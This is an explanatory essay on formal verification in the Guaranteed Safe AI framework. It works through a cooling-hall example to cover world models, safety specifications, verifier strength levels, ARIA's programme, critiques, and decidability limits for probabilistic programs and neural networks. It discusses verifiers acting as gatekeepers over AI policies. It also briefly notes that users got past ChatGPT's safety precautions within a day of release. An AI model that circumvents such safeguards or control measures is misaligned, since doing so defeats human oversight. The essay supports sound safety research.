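# What a formal verifier requires from the form of a world model

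## What does a verifier do with a world model?

Formal verification proves properties of a system by deduction from a mathematical description of it. Engineers have applied it to mission-critical software for decades, and some AI researchers now propose to apply it to AI systems that act in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of such proposals that share three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how states of the world follow from earlier states and actions. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often a limit on the probability of harm. A verifier is an algorithm that computes or bounds how well a policy (a rule for choosing actions) meets the specification inside the world model. The AI system that produced the policy can remain a black box, but the policy does not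 run unless the verifier can show that it meets the specification.

Without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that a program never prints a password. Most of the harms that worry people are later effects of those outputs, and verifying a claim about these effects requires a description of what causes what. Dalrymple and colleagues think testing is not an adequate substitute, because testers miss things. For example, ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

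### A cooling system with three states

Take a pump that cools a hall full of machines. In any given hour the hall is Normal, Hot or Failed, and a controller sets the pump to low or high. High speed uses more power and wears the pump, so nobody wants to run it all the time. Here is a world model of the hall, with invented numbers:

| State now | Pump | Normal next hour | Hot next hour | Failed next hour |
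|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | low | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Normal | high | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Hot | low | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Hot | high | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Failed | either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The specification is that the probability of reaching Failed within three hours, starting from Normal, must be at most 0.05. The controller's policy is to run the pump low when the hall is Normal and high when it is Hot.

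The verifier computes the probability of failure in a few steps. After one hour the hall is Hot with probability 0.10. After two hours it is Hot with probability 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.11. The hall can fail only from Hot, where the probability of failure is 0.10 per hour with the pump on high. The total probability of failure is therefore 0.10 × (0.10 + 0.11) = 0.021, and the policy passes. A controller that always runs the pump on low has a failure probability of 0.069 on the same model, and the verifier rejects it.

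Suppose the engineers do not know the 0.10. Their measurements show only that a Hot hall with the pump on high fails with a probability p between 0.05 and 0.15. The probability of staying Hot is still 0.20, and Normal gets the rest. The model now gives a set of distributions for that row of the table. The three-hour failure probability is 0.21 × p, which ranges from 0.0105 to 0.0315. Even the worst case is under the limit, so the policy still passes without an exact value for p. A set of possible behaviours with no probabilities attached is called nondeterminism, and a convex set of distributions like this one is called a credal set.

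### The formal definition

Dalrymple and colleagues give the general version in an appendix. It starts from a set A of actions, a set S of world states and a set O of observations. In the hall, A contains the two pump speeds, S contains the three states, and O contains the possible thermometer readings. They write Δ(X) for the set of all probability distributions over X and P(X) for the set of all subsets of X.

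- A policy is a function π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A). It takes the whole history of observations and actions, plus the latest observation, and returns a distribution over the next action. The star means "a sequence of any length". The hall's controller is a very simple case: it looks only at the latest reading (assume the thermometer always reveals the true state) and never randomises.
- A world model is a function m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). Give it a state and an action and it returns a set of distributions, each over the next observation and the next state together. Where the engineers know the probabilities exactly, the set has one member. Where they know only a range, it has many.
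- A safety specification is a function ψ : Π × M → [0, 1], where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. It assigns one number to each pair.
- A verifier for ψ is an algorithm V : Π × M → P([0, 1]). It computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of values between 0 and 1.

A guaranteed safe system then consists of π, m, ψ and V, provided that the verifier's output lies in some permissible set. For the hall, the permissible values range from 0 to 0.05.

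The third item is more complicated when the model returns many distributions, because the hall then has a range of failure probabilities and ψ must produce a single number. Whoever writes the specification must choose how to reduce the range to one number. The cautious choice is the worst case, 0.0315. The verifier may return the interval from 0.03 to 0.04 instead of the exact value, and that is enough to accept the policy.

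The definition also permits a verifier that never stops and keeps improving its estimates. Dalrymple and colleagues add a condition on how the successive sets should nest, but they seem to have printed it backwards. As written, the sets grow with time, but each set must lie inside the earlier ones for the estimates to improve.

### Soundness, tractability and accuracy

People who disagree about whether verification "works" for AI often have different properties in mind. One is soundness, which means that the verifier's bound is never on the wrong side of the true value in the model. For the hall with p = 0.10, a sound upper bound may be 0.021 or 0.04 but never 0.02. Simulation does not guarantee this, because a hundred three-hour runs of the model have about a 12 percent chance of showing no failure. An engineer who reported "zero" on that evidence would be underestimating the risk.

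A computation is tractable if the time and memory it needs grow slowly enough with the size of the model to be practical. Multiplying out the table is trivial for three states, but thirty interacting halls with three states each have 3³⁰ joint states, about 206 trillion, which is too many for this method.

A verifier's calculations can't establish whether the model accurately describes the world. Suppose the model omits a filter in the hall that clogs over the months. With a clogged filter, a Hot hall fails with probability 0.30 each hour, even with the pump on high. The real three-hour failure probability is then 0.21 × 0.30 = 0.063, which exceeds the limit. The verifier's bound of 0.0315, computed in microseconds, is still a theorem about the model, but it doesn't hold for the real hall.

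The engineers can repair this by widening the range for p to run from 0.05 to 0.30. The model now covers the clogged hall, but its worst case is 0.063, so the verifier rejects a controller that is good whenever the filter is clean. As a model covers more of what might happen, the verifier can approve fewer controllers, and if the model covered everything, it could approve none.

A model can leave out detail and still be accurate. The table omits water chemistry, air flow and the people who walk through the hall, but it can still be accurate if its ranges allow for their effects. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues don't ask for a complete model of the world, only one that covers all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too many behaviours.

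### How strong is the verifier's answer?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 3 are kinds of testing, from ad-hoc trials to randomised test templates. Levels 4 and 5 are fuzzing, in which a tool keeps generating new inputs to try to make the system fail. At level 5, the tool also uses the system's internal states.

Mathematics comes in at Level 6, where the verifier performs probabilistic inference with asymptotic convergence, which means that if it ran forever it would cover every possible input. Level 7 combines this with fuzzing, so that the search begins where failures are most likely. At both levels, the guarantee holds only in the limit, not after any finite amount of computation. In simulated runs of the cooling system, for example, the share of failed runs tends to 0.021, but convergence alone does not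 bound the error after a thousand runs. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, concedes that nobody can trust a particular estimate of this kind, since the search may have missed a whole region of possibilities. She adds that its trustworthiness rises steadily with computation. Convergence alone does not guarantee this steady improvement, because an estimate can get worse for a while on its way to the right value.

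Level 8 adds a formula for how much the verifier has covered after a finite time. In the hall example, with p = 0.10, there are eleven possible sequences of states over three hours. The five most likely have a total probability of 0.954, and none of them contains a failure. If the verifier stops after examining these five, it can treat the remaining 0.046 as failure. This gives an upper bound of 0.046 on the probability of failure, which is already below the limit, so the verifier doesn't need to examine the other six sequences.

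That last step takes the verifier to level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure. It works only because the leftover was measured in probability. If the formula had counted states instead ("99 percent of states covered"), the remaining one percent could account for nearly all the danger. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for fully formal proofs, since a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code, and people can inspect that code instead of the proof.

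They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but their definition of a guaranteed safe system also allows the "asymptotic guarantee" that levels 6 and 7 provide. A system can therefore be called "guaranteed safe" before its verifier has bounded anything.

### Where the model comes from

The hall's table used invented numbers. Real engineers would estimate them from logs, which are always consistent with several tables. Each world model consistent with the data is a theory, and the posterior is the probability distribution over theories given the data. Suppose the posterior from the maintenance log assigns probability 0.9 to a theory with a clean filter (p = 0.10) and 0.1 to a theory with a clogged one (p = 0.30). Averaged over the posterior, the three-hour failure probability is 0.0252, and the policy passes. Under the clogged theory alone, it is 0.063, and the policy fails. Because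 the two results can differ in this way, whoever writes the specification has to choose whether to judge the policy by the average or by the worst theory.

Exact posteriors usually take too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore turn to a neural network trained to draw theories with approximately their posterior probabilities (a neural posterior sampler). They expect the network to approach the true posterior as its size and training time grow. This is again a claim about the limit, this time about the model that the verifier receives. A verifier can be sound at level 9 and still compute its bound using theories from a sampler that has never drawn one that includes a clogged filter.

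### What ARIA asked for

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been paying people to work on the form of such models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals dated 11 April of that year, offered up to £3.5 million for a first year of theory. It sought a language in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and proof certificates. (A certificate is an object that establishes a claim and is easier to check than to find.)

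ARIA wanted the language to represent many, if not all, of a catalogue of model types: Markov processes like the cooling system, differential equations, Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving through a process), hybrid systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, and probabilistic programs, with large language models as a special case. The language should combine probability with nondeterminism and with partiality, where a model leaves some behaviour undefined. ARIA suggested credal sets as a baseline for probability and nondeterminism. People had to be able to combine models of different kinds. They should also be able to state and prove that one model is a sound abstraction of another, meaning a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the detailed one and perhaps more. The language should also be able to handle a neural network of a hundred million parameters without treating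 it as a black box.

For ARIA, correctness meant that, for every model in a class, the probability of harm stays below a limit set by society. This is the worst-case reading of the hall's range for p. In the call, ARIA also said it cared more about how briefly the language could describe a system than about how much computation it would take to analyse one. It left tractability to later parts of the programme, including one that would fine-tune AI systems to write models and search for proofs.

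The machine-learning part of the programme no longer exists. In an interview published in November, ARIA (2025) explained that it would probably have selected no team for this work, because it had come to expect many of the needed capabilities to arrive by default. According to the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning into tooling. It also gave up on its original plan to build agreement that powerful AI should only run behind a verifying "gatekeeper". Ammann, who now directs the programme, judges that timely international consensus on this has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, with cybersecurity as the first application, and is due to end in late 2027.

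The mathematical goals have since become more ambitious, and Ammann wants models whose state spaces need not be finite, discrete or even finite-dimensional. For climate, epidemics and the macroeconomy, though, she allows that verification may have to check consistency instead of correctness, although a consistent model can still be wrong.

### Can a model of an open world be accurate enough?

Dickson (2024) criticizes the whole approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to symbol systems, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules to prove things from. His best example is the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not bring the lander down, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites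 an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even a flawless proof would not reduce the other 80 percent.

Dickson expects worse for the threats that matter most. He says that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the person. In 2022 researchers simulated one deliberately minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly thinks such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson concludes that the best anyone can hope for is guarantees "about rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time".

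Some of this misses. Dickson takes most advocates to be promising failure rates of zero, and Martinez Suñe answered him that the specification can itself contain a probability of harm, as the hall's 0.05 does. The body simulation is also more than the problem requires. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, explains in the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the idea for DNA synthesis machines was to check each order against a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. That needs a model of the machine and no model of the human body. (It does need a good list.)

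His main point, that the proof is about the model, still holds. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, but reply that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Someone who relies on tests assumes, usually without saying so, that future inputs will resemble the test inputs.

In other words, the choice is between stated and unstated assumptions, and stated ones have the practical advantage that a machine can monitor them. A monitor in the hall can compare the thermometer's readings with what the model allows and switch to a cruder backup controller when they disagree. The guarantee is conditional on the model, and the monitor checks that condition. A critic in the discussion under Ammann's post therefore seems wrong to treat monitoring as an admission that there is no real guarantee. The monitor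 can still act too late if the first sign of the clogged filter is the failure itself.

The same critic's better objection is that sound models of the real world will be too wide to be useful. Ammann's defence is that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" may be true and sufficient for the proof even if nobody can predict the temperature. This works when somebody understands the system well enough to know that 50 is a valid upper bound. Ammann accepts this limit, saying the approach suits domains with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not think it promising for chatbots. Another commenter asked how one would soundly over-approximate human psychology, and nobody in the thread had an answer.

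Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a way to account for model error. If the model is wrong in each step with probability at most ε, given that it has been right so far, then a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The value of ε is itself a claim about the world that no proof establishes. If each step is an hour and ε is one in a thousand, the bound is 99.7 percent over three hours and about 49 percent over a 30-day month. Dickson's "short periods of time" is therefore a fair description, unless ε is tiny or something re-checks the model along the way.

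The weakest argument in the reply by Dalrymple and colleagues is that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. It might, but such a system needs only one plan to work, while a verifier has to cover everything the policy might lead to. The system's knowledge may also be stored in billions of network weights, in a form from which no verifier can compute a bound. Hidden knowledge is also a problem for the claim that a world model makes assumptions explicit. The claim is true of the hall's table, which anyone can read, but a trained black-box simulator would also count as a world model, and its assumptions are as well hidden as those of any other neural network.

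The objection is weakest for software, where people wrote the rules and can give them to the verifier. Dickson himself expects verification to remain worthwhile there. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified components, one of them an operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attack by hired hackers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She lists as an open question how fast the method can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering.

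## When does a safety question about a model have an answer that can be computed?

The definition of a verifier treats ψ(π, m) as a number that exists before anyone tries to compute it. The table, the policy and the phrase "reaches Failed within three hours" together fix this number at 0.021 for the cooling hall. A formal semantics is the rule that assigns each model and each question exactly one mathematical value. A sound bound needs a formal semantics, because a bound can be "never on the wrong side of the true value" only if a true value exists. Even with a formal semantics, there may be no algorithm that finds the value, and this is the case for some quite simple kinds of model.

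### Three ways to state a question

Under a fixed policy, the hall is a finite Markov chain, meaning it has finitely many states and a fixed probability for every move. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the probability of reaching Failed is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that end there.

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also toss coins. Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, define a small language with four constructs: assigning a value to a variable, running one program after another, tossing a biased coin, and repeating a block while a condition holds. At any moment, the state of a run consists of the remaining program, the values of the variables, the coin tosses so far and their joint probability. One or two rules per construct define how each step changes this state.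 The expected value of a variable is its final value times the probability of the run, summed over all runs that finish. Runs that never finish add nothing to the sum, which matters for safety specifications because a run that loops forever is counted as harmless.

The English sentence "running this controller will cause serious harm within three hours" has no single probability, because it doesn't define "serious harm". If serious harm means that the hall fails, the probability is 0.021. If it means that the hall spends two consecutive hours outside Normal, which might ruin some machines, the probability is 0.057. If a single Hot hour counts as serious harm, the probability is 0.271. The controller meets the limit of 0.05 only under the first definition.

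Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is a vague predicate with disputed edge cases, and that a formal specification would need definitions of both harm and causation. Some requirements are easier to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, think it "quite easy" to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and contrast this with "don't drive humanity extinct". Even the easier requirement involves decisions, such as how to treat a thief whose stolen password is valid.

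### What "decidable" means

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly after a finite time. It is semi-decidable if an algorithm stops and answers yes whenever yes is correct, but may run forever otherwise. The standard example of a problem that is semi-decidable but not decidable is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. If the program stops, running it will eventually confirm this, but no algorithm can confirm that a program runs forever in every case where it does.

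These definitions apply to classes of models. If a class is undecidable, no general method can answer the safety question for every model in it, but it may still be possible to verify a particular model.

### Finite models

Questions about reaching a state in a finite Markov chain are decidable, even with no time limit. Let x be the probability that the hall ever fails starting from Normal, and y the same starting from Hot. With the controller from before, the table gives x = 0.9x + 0.1y and y = 0.7x + 0.2y + 0.1. The only solution is x = y = 1, so the hall is certain to fail eventually. (The three-hour limit was doing a lot of work.)

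A finite Markov chain whose transition probabilities are fractions gives one linear equation per state for the probability of reaching failure. The verifier first finds the states from which failure is unreachable and sets their probability of failure to zero. The remaining equations have exactly one solution, which can be found by Gaussian elimination.

The answer can still be computed when the model allows finitely many nondeterministic choices in each state, provided that whoever makes the choices can see the current state. Some worst-case strategy then always makes the same choice in the same state, so the verifier has only finitely many strategies to try.

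A safety question can be undecidable when the choices come from someone who cannot see the state. Suppose an attacker can send commands to a system for as long as he likes but gets no information back. No algorithm can determine, for every finite model, whether some sequence of commands causes harm with probability at least ¼.

The proof encodes Post's correspondence problem in the model. The problem starts with a finite set of tiles, each with one string on top and another below, and each tile can be used any number of times. The task is to decide whether some row of tiles spells the same string along the top and the bottom. No algorithm can do this for every set of tiles.

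We can write the strings with the digits 1 and 2 and read each one as a fraction in base 3, so that "12" becomes 1/3 + 2/9 and different strings have different values. We can build a machine with the states Undecided, Yes and No, in which each command lays one tile. If the tile's top string has n digits and value t, the machine moves from Undecided to Yes with probability t, stays Undecided with probability 1/3ⁿ, and otherwise moves to No. After any row of tiles, the probability of Yes equals the value of the whole top string.

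A similar machine handles the bottom strings. A hidden fair coin flip at the start determines which machine runs, and the model reverses the answer if it is the bottom machine. The final answer is then Yes with probability P = ½ + ½(top − bottom), which equals ½ only if the two strings match. The full model runs two independent copies of this process, and harm occurs if the first ends in Yes and the second does not. The probability of harm is P(1 − P), which reaches its maximum of ¼ only at P = ½. So the attacker can reach ¼ with a row of at least one tile exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

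This model needs only a few dozen states. A cap on the number of commands would make the question decidable again, because there would be finitely many sequences to check. Fixing the sequence in advance by a simple rule would also work, because the model would then become an ordinary Markov chain. The result therefore matters more for finding the best policy under partial observation, or for verifying safety against everything a blind attacker might do, than for checking one given policy. The construction also depends on the threshold being exactly ¼. With a threshold of 0.26, the answer for this model is always no, though this doesn't show that a margin would help with every model.

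### Programs with loops

If the world model is a probabilistic program, a verifier can face the halting problem even when there is no attacker. Kaminski and Katoen take any ordinary program Q and build a new program that tosses a fair coin. On heads it sets a variable to 1, and on tails it runs Q first and sets the variable to 1 only if Q stops. If setting the variable to 1 represents harm, the probability of harm is 1 when Q stops and ½ when it does not. An algorithm that could always tell whether this probability exceeds ½ would therefore solve the halting problem.

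A verifier can follow every branch a little further at each stage and add up the probability of the harm found so far. This total never decreases and eventually passes every number below the true value, so lower bounds are enumerable, meaning that an algorithm can list them all. Kaminski and Katoen prove that no algorithm can do this for upper bounds on expected values, which are the bounds a safety verifier needs.

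The verifier can still bound the probability of harm. A run can end in harm, end without harm, or never end. As with the five likeliest histories of the hall, the verifier can count every run as harm unless it has already ended without harm, which gives a sound upper bound at every moment. The bound converges to the probability of harm plus the probability of never ending. If someone has proved that the program ends with probability one, the verifier can compute the probability of harm to any desired precision.

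A modeller should write programs that provably end, but there is no general test for whether a program ends. Kaminski and Katoen show that deciding whether a program ends with probability one is harder than the halting problem, since no algorithm can reliably confirm even the yes answers. This is because a program can choose a whole number i at random, with every number having some chance, and then run another program Q on input i. It ends with probability one only if Q stops on every input, so deciding whether it does means solving the halting problem for infinitely many inputs.

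When a program's output has no upper limit, a proof that it terminates isn't enough to let an algorithm list all upper bounds on its expected output. Another of their programs draws two random numbers, i with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ and k with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. It outputs 2ᵏ⁺¹ if Q stops on input i after exactly k steps, and 0 otherwise. Checking this takes only k steps of Q, so the program ends with probability one. The large output cancels the small probability of k, so the expected output is the sum of 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ over all inputs i on which Q stops. This sum is 1 if Q stops on every input and less than 1 otherwise. An algorithm that listed all upper bounds would therefore list one below 1 exactly when Q runs forever on some input, but no algorithm can confirm this for every such Q.

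So it may be impossible to confirm by computation that "the expected damage is at most a million pounds", even when it is possible to confirm that "the probability of harm is at most 0.05". A cap on the damage solves the problem, because the unfinished runs can then add no more to the expected damage than the cap times their probability. A limit on the variance of the damage is harder still to confirm. *Inferring Covariances for Probabilistic Programs* (Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja, 2016) proves that neither lower nor upper bounds on variances are enumerable in general. The variance is the expected square minus the square of the expected value, so a bound from either side needs an upper bound on one of these two terms.

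### Conditioning on a measurement

World models also have to take in data, which is harder when the data are exact real numbers. Suppose a program picks a clean or a clogged filter, with probability ½ each, and then produces a continuous sensor reading between 0 and 1. The engineers see 0.5 and want the posterior probability that the filter is clogged. Any exact reading has probability zero, so the usual ratio of probabilities is zero divided by zero. The engineers have to calculate the ratio for an interval around 0.5 instead, and take its limit as the interval shrinks.

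Computing that limit can require solving the halting problem. Suppose a clean filter gives a uniform reading. A clogged filter does too, except that if some program Q stops after k steps, the model discards any reading within 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ of 0.5 and draws again. To produce a reading, the model has to run Q for only a limited number of steps (more of them the closer the reading is to 0.5), so it ends with probability one. If Q never stops, a reading of 0.5 carries no information about the filter, and the posterior probability of a clog stays at ½. If Q does stop, a clogged filter cannot produce readings very near 0.5, so that probability is 0. No algorithm can distinguish these cases for every Q, so no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and an exact reading and compute the posterior, even roughly.

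Real sensors report only a finite number of digits, which removes the difficulty. A reading "between 0.495 and 0.505" has positive probability, so the posterior is an ordinary ratio of two probabilities. Both are computable if the program ends with probability one. The modeller only has to include the sensor's rounding in the model instead of treating the reading as exact.

### Neural networks as dynamics

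A neural network can serve as the part of a world model that computes the next state from the current state and action. Many networks use ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of positive units, the network is an affine function, i.e. a linear function plus a constant. With k units there are at most 2ᵏ patterns, and linear inequalities describe the inputs that produce each one.

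Suppose the possible starting states form a box, and the question is whether the temperature can exceed 50 degrees after one step. The verifier can answer by solving at most 2ᵏ linear programs, each maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. Ten steps are equivalent to one pass through a network ten times as deep. The question is therefore decidable for any fixed number of steps, though the computation may take too long to be practical.

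Without a limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable for piecewise affine maps even when the state consists of two numbers, because two real numbers can store the full state of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and finitely many internal states. The fractional digits of x store the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first, and the whole-number part of x stores the internal state. The digits of y store the symbol under the head and those to its right.

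The machine's next move depends only on the whole-number part of x and the leading digits of both numbers, which determine which of finitely many rectangles contains the point (x, y). Moving the head shifts a digit from one number to the other. This multiplies one number by the base, divides the other by it and adds constants, so the map is affine on each rectangle. Deciding whether the point ever enters the region for "stopped" is the halting problem again. If the digits are chosen so that the rectangles have gaps between them, a ReLU network can compute this map exactly.

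The construction needs unlimited precision. Any noise in the numbers would erase the far end of the tape, so it represents a cooling hall poorly. But it does mean that no exact verifier for ReLU dynamics over unlimited time can be guaranteed to always finish.

A verifier can still prove that particular networks are safe. Suppose the engineers guess that a temperature between 15 and 45 degrees always stays in that range. The verifier only has to check that one step from any temperature in the range ends in the range, which is decidable. If it does, every later step stays in the range too, and the range is a certificate. Ammann wants her programme's infrastructure to support certificates of this general kind, found by AI and checked by a small trusted program. They would be used in cases such as a neural network that controls a power grid, where a closed-form proof "may not be tractable".

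No certificate format with a sound checker can cover every safe network. If a network reaches the unsafe region from a known starting state, simulation will eventually show it. If every safe network also had a certificate that the checker accepted, an algorithm could decide whether any network is safe by simulating it while trying every possible certificate, until one of the two succeeded. But this question is undecidable, so some safe networks must have no such certificate.

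Many networks also use smooth functions built from exponentials, such as the sigmoid, or the softmax that turns scores into probabilities. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers made from addition, multiplication, comparison, "for all" and "there exists". He also asked whether such an algorithm exists when the exponential function is added, and mathematicians have long treated this as an open problem. An algorithm for it would decide every fixed-step question about these networks. Without one, exact verification can't rely on Tarski's result for these networks.

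### Allowing a small error

Engineers rarely care whether a temperature limit is 50 degrees or 49.99, and delta-decidability makes use of this. The verifier uses a small margin δ and answers either "the temperature never reaches 50" or "the temperature can exceed 50 − δ". Its answer must be true. If the real maximum lies between 50 − δ and 50, both answers are true and the verifier may give either.

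For a fixed number of steps and a bounded box of starting states, an algorithm can always bound the network's maximum output to within δ in finite time. It cuts the box into small cells, computes an interval that contains all the network's outputs on each cell, and keeps cutting until its lower and upper bounds on the overall maximum differ by less than δ. If the upper bound is below 50, every output is below 50. Otherwise the lower bound is above 50 − δ, so at least one output is above 50 − δ.

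Cutting the box into cells works because a continuous function on a bounded box varies by less than any chosen amount within each cell, once the cells are small enough. The method also handles exponentials, since a computer can bound eˣ above and below as tightly as needed. On an unbounded domain, the verifier could need infinitely many cells.

The verifier never approves a controller that can reach 50 degrees, but it may reject one that peaks at 49.995. In that case the engineers can try a smaller δ. This may take much longer, because 20 inputs, each cut into 100 parts, produce 10⁴⁰ cells.

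### Isn't every real computer finite?

All the undecidability proofs above rely on unlimited memory, precision or plan length. A real computer has finite memory and rounds its numbers. If its program is fixed and uses no randomness, it must eventually repeat a state, and from then on it loops. A verifier can run it until the first repeat and see everything it will ever do. If the program uses coin tosses, the computer is a finite Markov chain, and safety questions about it are still decidable. Undecidability therefore seems not to apply to real machines.

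This is right as a point of logic, and it is why the argument that nobody can verify AI because the halting problem is undecidable fails. That argument would fail anyway, because engineers may choose to deploy only systems they can verify.

Listing every state is infeasible even for ten 32-bit numbers, which have 2³²⁰ joint values, about 2 × 10⁹⁶. A computer checking 10¹⁸ of these per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵. A useful verifier therefore has to exploit some structure in the model. For finite models, this is often the same structure that makes the infinite versions decidable (affine pieces, provable termination, a bounded box).

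A network over the real numbers and the same network in rounded arithmetic are different functions, so a proof about one does not automatically hold for the other. If the rounded network will control the pump, the proof has to bound the rounding errors.

### Sentences without a formal meaning

All the cases so far had a formal semantics, even those where no algorithm can find the value. A direct predictor is a neural network that outputs a posterior probability for a statement without returning a theory, and it can lack a formal semantics. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose such a network for statements in English, mathematics or code.

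Formal rules define part of a statement's meaning. Each basic statement gets a variable that is 1 if the statement is true, and the truth of a compound with "and" or "not" follows from the truth of its parts. As far as these statements go, a possible world is a list of which variables are 1. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is true in a world if its variable is 1 there, but no formal rule connects that variable to actual rain in Montreal.

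The framework excludes strings that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", and replaces them with reports that somebody said them. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this conversion but no algorithm, so the framework has no formal test for whether a vague sentence about "serious harm" has a truth value.

Instead, they expect the network to learn what a statement means from how it fits with paraphrases, translations, measurements and everything else in the data. They list this as an assumption and concede that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a statement means what people intend. They suggest testing whether the answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation and respect contradictions between statements. Such tests would detect an inconsistent network, but a network could pass them all while always taking "serious harm" to mean the failure of the hall and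 never two hours outside Normal.

Where the intended reading remains unclear, they want the network to express this as uncertainty. If it gives equal weight to the three readings of the sentence about the hall, its answer is the average of 0.021, 0.057 and 0.271, or about 0.116. This average isn't the probability of serious harm on any of the readings, though it may be sensible to report to a person. A verifier could instead use the worst reading, 0.271, but only if somebody writes the readings down as sets of states or paths.

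The network is a mathematical function, so it assigns one value to each question, and a verifier could in principle prove that its output for a certain sentence stays below 0.05. That would be a theorem about the network's output, and turning it into a bound on harm in a world model requires a rule that specifies in which states of the model the sentence is true.

The rule doesn't have to be handwritten, or even correct. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications in probabilistic logic that use neural networks for concepts that are hard to define. For example, a network could classify each state of the hall as harmful or not. A harmful state would then be any state the network classifies as harmful, and every question about the probability of reaching such a state would have a single answer. The network may well misclassify some states, but people can look for those errors and argue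 about them because every state of the model has a definite classification.

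## Which probabilities must be exact, and when is a bound enough?

A verifier may not need the exact answer to a safety question, even when an algorithm can find it. A bound is often enough and can require much less computation.

This section uses a second cooling hall, simpler than the first, to keep the arithmetic short. Its pump has only one speed. Each hour, a Normal hall becomes Hot with probability 0.02 and otherwise stays Normal. A Hot hall fails with probability 0.08 and otherwise returns to Normal. A Failed hall stays Failed.

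### The questions a verifier asks

The most common question is how likely the system is to reach a harmful state within n steps. The hall can't fail in the first hour, because it has to become Hot first. It fails in the second hour with probability 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016, and in the third with probability 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.001568. The probability of failure within three hours is therefore exactly 0.003168.

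The specification needs a time horizon. Without one, the failure probability is useless, because this hall, like the first one, eventually fails with probability 1. It lasts 637.5 hours on average, but a hall that lasted ten thousand years on average would also have a failure probability of 1. This hall's failure probability rises from 0.036 over a day to 0.23 over a week and 0.68 over 30 days. With a limit of 0.05, it passes for any horizon up to 33 hours.

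The verifier may also have to take evidence into account. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the hall is Hot and 0.01 if it is Normal, and the alarm sounds at the end of the first hour. The probability of an alarm at that time is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0278. The probability of an alarm followed by failure within the three hours is 0.018 × 0.08 + 0.0098 × 0.0016, or about 0.00146. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability of failure given the alarm, about 0.052, which is above the limit even though the probability before the alarm was far below it.

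Finally, a verifier can use the worst case over a set of policies or theories. In a Markov decision process (MDP), somebody chooses an action in each state, and each action's possible outcomes have known probabilities. The verifier can compute the highest probability of harm over all possible choices of action, which covers an operator or attacker whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Theories are different, because the true theory doesn't change from hour to hour. Suppose one theory has the probabilities 0.02 and 0.08 from above, and another has 0.04 for both. Under either theory, the two-hour failure probability is 0.0016. A verifier that takes the higher probability at each step gets 0.04 × 0.08 = 0.0032, which is a sound bound for both theories but twice as high as necessary.

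Someone also has to specify what the set contains. Wing (2020) makes this point about machine-learned models in *Trustworthy AI*. These models are meant to work only for certain distributions of data, so requiring a proof for every distribution would be too demanding, and the specification has to describe the class of distributions the proof must cover. Wing lists how to do this as an open question.

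### Which side of the truth?

To approve a policy, the verifier has to show that the probability of harm is at most a set limit. If the limit is 0.05, an upper bound of 0.04 is enough, whether the true value is 0.039 or 0.0001. An estimate of 0.04 is not enough if the true value could be higher by an unknown amount. If the estimate has a proven maximum error of 0.005, the verifier can use 0.045 as an upper bound.

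Some decisions need a lower bound as well. To prove that a policy breaks the limit, the verifier needs a lower bound above that limit. To prove that one policy is safer than another, it needs to show that the first policy's upper bound is below the second's lower bound.

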